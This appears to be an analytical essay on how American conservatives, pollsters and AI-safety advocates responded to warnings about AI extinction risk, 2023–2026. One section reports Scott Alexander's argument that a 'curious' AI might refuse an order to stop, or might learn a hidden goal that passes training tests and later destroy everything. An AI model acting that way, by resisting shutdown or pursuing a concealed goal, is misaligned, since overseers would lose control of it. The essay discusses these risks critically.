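Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. Bret Baier, one of Fox's main news anchors, interviewed him for his podcast on September 10. In the episode description, *Former Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon on the True Threat of AI*, Markey (2026) presents Coxon as an insider "sounding the alarm" and promises that the episode will cover what must be done "before it's too late." Markey does not suggest that listeners should doubt him.

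Some conservatives were far more hostile to the AI warnings in the news that month. On September 16, the conservative site HotAir published Strom's (2026) column *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*. Strom argued that AI companies were promoting fear to form a cartel and become "too big to fail," and that Democrats were helping because they wanted to decide what AI presents as reality. He called this "the COVID playbook," in which frightened people accept things they would normally refuse.

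Strom was worried about "totalitarian information control" through AI, and he gave the example of Google's image generator, which had drawn black Vikings and Founding Fathers. Carlson had put the same worry first on *Fox & Friends* in 2023, but unlike Strom, he did not dismiss the risk of an AI takeover.

His suspicion of the companies is reasonable, since large firms often benefit from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, so the profit motive doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. That motive also explains why an executive would call for regulation better than it explains why an employee would quit.

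### What Republicans tell pollsters

Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but a larger share of Democrats do. The AP-NORC polling center surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats the figure was 76%, and among Republicans it was 54%. The gap was smaller in an Economist/YouGov poll that began in late May, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). Because different pollsters ran the two surveys, the lower Republican figure in September may not be a real decline.

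About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The parties hardly differed on either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to want the government to compete with China, so many people share Beck's wish to control AI and also beat China.

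Their story also quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, without giving his party. He worried first about his job, imagining self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody." Carlson's 2018 case for banning driverless trucks was about men like Theusch. Like Carlson, Theusch moved easily between talking about job loss and talking about an AI takeover.

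Poll results about AI and extinction vary widely with the wording. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival," according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, which is a much stronger view than being concerned that it could. Only 6% of the magazine's respondents listed AI among their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

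In August 2023, Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to think AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (78% to 75%), according to a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023). When YouGov asked in September 2026 how serious the risks of AI were, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans said "very serious," according to its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These questions differ too much to measure a change, but since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked a similar question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

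| Pew survey | All adults more concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | roughly 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The national figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives most of the party figures through 2025. Roser gives the 2026 party figures, from a sample of 3,488 adults. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew (2025), which put Republicans about 15 points ahead of Democrats in 2021. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

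Republican concern peaked in 2023 and then fell by about ten points, even as Carlson told Rogan that we should strangle AI in its crib and a growing number of conservative hosts took up the subject. Trump's return to office is a likely reason, since his administration has promoted AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Carlson may have kept Republican concern from falling further, but Pew's figures can't show whether he did.

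Only about one in ten Republicans told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, a majority of Republicans agreed that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

### Did Carlson change their minds?

The largest jump in concern in Pew's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. Carlson interviewed Musk during that period, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter also arrived in the same few months. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and by roughly 14 among Republicans. If Carlson had been the main cause, concern should have risen much more in the party that watched him. Something that reached both parties, such as ChatGPT, is a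 better explanation.

On April 3, 2023, two weeks before Carlson's interview with Musk aired on Fox, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth." Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so nearly half were already worried. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on November 20, the total was slightly lower, with 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned.

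The interview may still have affected the people who watched it. Carlson's program drew roughly three million viewers a night, a little over 1% of American adults. If Musk had convinced all of them, and none had been worried before, the national figure would have risen by about one point, which a survey of 2,000 people can't reliably detect.

A better test would question the same people before and after a broadcast and compare Carlson's viewers with similar people who watched something else. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, made a similar comparison between Carlson's audience and that of Sean Hannity, another Fox host. Carlson had warned about the coronavirus early, while Hannity played it down. The paper found that Carlson's viewers changed their behavior sooner, and that places with relatively more exposure to Hannity had more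 cases and deaths early in the pandemic. So Carlson can probably influence his viewers when he warns them about an unfamiliar danger. But the virus soon reached viewers' own towns, which confirmed his warning. A warning about superintelligence is much harder for them to check.

Electricity bills are among the other likely causes of the later politics of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their main concern, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job losses. Support for a new data center nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly bill. People can worry about these costs without watching political commentary. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026, candidates of both parties in competitive races were avoiding Trump's enthusiasm for data centers.

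Distrust of technology companies probably contributes to alarm about AI too, though it explains Democrats' worries better than Republicans'. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and that Republicans are the most trusting political group.

Audiences can also influence hosts, because a host who depends on subscribers has good reason to notice what they are already angry about. When Carlson argued with O'Leary about the Utah data center in May 2026, the project had already angered residents across the state. Owens, Jones and Ellsworth all criticized data centers that month.

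## How did people working on AI safety respond?

Seven months after Carlson's appearance on Rogan's podcast, Otto Barten quoted it approvingly in Time. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by informing public debate. His article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, was published on November 15, 2024, ten days after Trump's re-election. Barten argued that many people close to Trump recognized the danger, including Musk and Trump's daughter Ivanka. He wrote that even Carlson had provided "common-sense commentary."

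Barten quoted Carlson asking why people who believed AI would extinguish or enslave humanity were sitting back and allowing it, but left out the suggestion, from the same conversation, of blowing up the data centers. Such talk gives opponents an easy target. Mike Solana mocked the idea as an "AI doomer suggestion" in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published in his technology newsletter, Pirate Wires.

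Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once humans came too close to losing control of AI. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had arrived. Current AI and specialized systems, such as those for finding medicines, could continue. More general systems could too, if their developers showed that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year.

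The treaty's threshold of a 0.002% risk a year, or one loss of control in 50,000 years, is hard to apply. Barten took the figure from nuclear reactors, whose parts and failures engineers understand far better than anyone understands a new AI model. He also conceded that a breakthrough might produce human-level AI after only a few months of training, which would leave the institutes little time to notice. By March 2025 his group had expanded the idea into a 34-page paper, according to the London Futurists podcast, which interviewed him about it.

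On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to Barten's account of Trump's circle. The commenter argued that Donald and Ivanka Trump wanted the United States to build human-level AI before China did, whereas campaigners for a treaty wanted nobody to build it yet. The commenter compared confusing the two to confusing Cold War hawks with the scientists who campaigned against the arms race, because both groups thought nuclear weapons were important. Someone replied in the article's defense that people often come to worry about powerful AI only after they take its power seriously. That does happen, but an official who takes AI's power seriously may also decide to build it faster. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

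### Would a truth-seeking AI spare people?

Barten counted Musk as an ally, but Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular in the AI-safety community, had already written a long rebuttal of Musk's own plan for safe AI. In July 2023 Musk restated the idea behind TruthGPT as a plan for his company xAI to build a "maximally curious" AI, which would spare people because they are interesting. Alexander published his rebuttal, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that month.

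He pointed out that scientists also find fruit flies interesting, and the flies seldom benefit. A curious AI might keep half of humanity happy and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn enough about human happiness and move on to something else. These examples also count against Musk's comparison with chimpanzees, because interest alone doesn't lead to protection.

His other objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Developers train a model by rewarding some behavior and discouraging other behavior, but many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. An AI rewarded for exploring jungles and distant moons may learn to value discovery, or it may learn to maximize its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. The second AI would pass the same tests, but once powerful enough, it might destroy the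 solar system so that there was nothing left for it not to know.

Alexander thought developers should first make AI that follows orders. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. If he began with a curious AI, it might not obey an order to stop. But an obedient AI gives power to whoever issues the orders, a danger Carlson later stressed. Alexander hoped that many people would have such systems and that governments would keep one another in check, as they do now. This is much less reassuring if one company or country gets far ahead.

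He sympathized with part of the complaint about bias. He disliked the idea of permanently building the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 into AI, partly because it might prevent moral progress. Others doubted that Musk was the person to fix the problem. Experts questioned his neutrality in an ABC News report, *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023).

Musk's plan did reassure some people. One LessWrong user described a friend and Musk fan who thought the risk of extinction was no problem because xAI would win the race and release a maximally curious superintelligence. The user answered that people mostly value truth because it helps them get other things they want. An AI could be excellent at finding the truth and use what it finds for almost any purpose.

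Carlson had also asked Musk what exactly was dangerous, and AI-safety writers were arguing at the time about how to answer that question. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the argument that AI is dangerous, with premises and a conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly roundup of AI news, agreed that the community needed one and called its reasons for not having one "excuses." He also said that if you don't offer a specific scenario, people call the danger impossible, but if you do, they treat it as your prediction and dismiss the whole danger once they doubt a single step. Musk's answer to Carlson, an AI that manipulates opinion on social media, could be dismissed in the same way.

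### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

In early September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the case for stopping superintelligence in a speech at the fifth National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff, and the speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Miller described himself there as a conservative, but he was also a longtime member of the AI-safety community. He posted the full text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), explaining that most AI-safety advocates lean left and were neglecting allies in the party that controlled the government.

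Miller argued that superintelligence would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he said that developers can't inspect a modern AI line by line like ordinary software, because it has over a trillion numerical settings, which would take about 130,000 years to read aloud. He said nobody knows how to make it share human interests. He also said that the head of every major AI company had warned of extinction, and he put the chance of it at well over 50%.

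Not knowing how a system works is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself make extinction likely. Miller skipped the usual argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather power. He had found that many listeners were "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if people survived.

He chose examples for his audience. He warned that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values." He said conservatives who wanted secure borders should worry about "alien intelligences" multiplying in data centers and taking every job, which would leave every family on welfare. He also said AI girlfriends and boyfriends would make ordinary spouses seem dull, and Silicon Valley atheists would worship a "sand-god" made of silicon. Carlson had raised a similar religious objection when talking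 to Rogan.

On China, Miller said that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that once both understood this, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. That depends on how confident each government is that it could control a superintelligence. Building one is tempting when the expected gain from controlling it exceeds the expected loss from losing control. If losing control would be ten times as bad as keeping it would be good, a government would need to be about 91% confident, so even fairly optimistic leaders should stop, but overconfident ones might not. And if a government expects its rival to build one anyway, stopping won't spare it the loss. A ban would therefore need inspections even if both governments understood the danger.

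Miller wanted a global shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced by laws and treaties. He also wanted people to ostracize the developers and treat them as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith." Hours after his talk, he spoke from the audience to confront Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, and told him that the AI industry shared virtually none of the conference's ideology. The Verge's report on the conference, which the Institute for Family Studies reproduced as *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), opens with this exchange.

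Most of the other AI speakers had different fears, almost none of which required believing that an AI takeover was plausible. Senator Josh Hawley talked about unemployment, Mike Benz about censorship, and Rachel Bovard about transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond human limits. Michael Toscano, who runs a family-policy initiative on technology, argued that beating China was a poor reason to give up a happier future for one's children, and suggested learning from labor unions. In his closing remarks, Bannon called AI "a bottomless pit" and said he didn't want Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans.

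### The argument over alliances

The practical case for working with conservatives is strong. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and neither party comes close to that alone. Republicans have also shown they will vote against the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, a ban that had also appalled Rogan. One LessWrong commenter wrote that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand," and compared an alliance with the right to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

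But the same two-thirds rule makes it dangerous to drive Democrats away. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, liked the idea of appealing to conservative values and had expected to endorse Miller's post, but he found the talk "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself." Miller had listed "Rationalists," the usual name for people around LessWrong, among those who wanted AI to be their new god. Sotala thought conservatives who believed this would ignore the people who knew most about the danger. He also worried that liberals who heard AI described as a liberal project might support it.

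Miller replied that he would use different arguments with liberals, such as the gap between AI trillionaires and unemployed workers. He also defended the hostility, saying that laws and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have." He thought technical safety research often served to make AI companies look responsible while they raced ahead. Offending the researchers does little harm if safety research can't work in time, but it could do a lot if the research might work, or if a government needs researchers to check that others are obeying a treaty.

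Sotala also disputed Miller's claim that big AI companies want people's closest relationships to be with AI. He agreed that this was true of the companion characters in Musk's Grok, and later that it was partly true of Meta, but pointed out that other companies trained their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about people falling for flattering chatbots, which would have kept the concern about marriage without the insult.

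Miller claimed that people who know more about AI think extinction more likely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that thousands of well-informed people work at AI companies. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI *risk*. The narrower claim is easier to defend but proves less, because people who already fear extinction are more likely to study AI risk.

Another reader asked whether Miller really shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it manipulative to talk as if he did. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic improvements but opposed replacing humanity with machines. Miller depends on being trusted, and he risked that trust by attacking "Bay Area atheists" in front of a religious audience while explaining his own beliefs elsewhere.

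Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected mainly to Miller's conduct. He appreciated some of Miller's work but said that Miller had repeatedly broken the norms of reasonable discussion, especially on Twitter, and he quoted several personal insults. He also accused Miller of calling for violence, but after searching he said he had found no clear example and apologized in case he was wrong. Miller said that he had never called for violence in some 80,000 posts, and that Twitter was for influence and persuasion and LessWrong's standards didn't apply there. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk had just been assassinated, and Miller refused to accept anyone calling strong words "aggressive" that day. Another commenter accused Habryka of posting insults himself.

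Some critics doubted that the alliance would last. A user called dr_s argued that many conservatives mainly disliked AI's political slant, which a company could fix by releasing a "MAGA AI" that was no safer. He also thought that much of the movement would follow Trump if Trump embraced AI. Republican concern did fall after 2023, as Trump's administration promoted AI. But the speakers at NatCon attacked the industry even though Trump had backed Stargate, and Bannon later signed open letters asking for limits. Sotala's fear about liberals has not come true so far. Democrats have grown more worried about AI since the talk, though one speech could hardly have moved national opinion either way.

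Miller judged his talk a success because it brought good questions and interest from conservative media. A randomized experiment would be a better test. Researchers could show some Republicans and Democrats his version and others Sotala's gentler one, then ask everyone for their views on a treaty and on safety researchers. If Miller's version won more Republicans than it lost Democrats, he would have a good case for the harsh language.

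Safety researchers were already talking to conservative audiences in other ways. Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room* interviewed Miller at the time of the conference and had recently interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares and Yudkowsky also went on the podcast of American Compass, a conservative think tank focused on family, community and industry. Its founder, Oren Cass, was skeptical in *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* and pressed them on whether meaningful safeguards were possible, where to draw a realistic line between risk and progress, and how to weigh the downsides of stopping against those of continuing.
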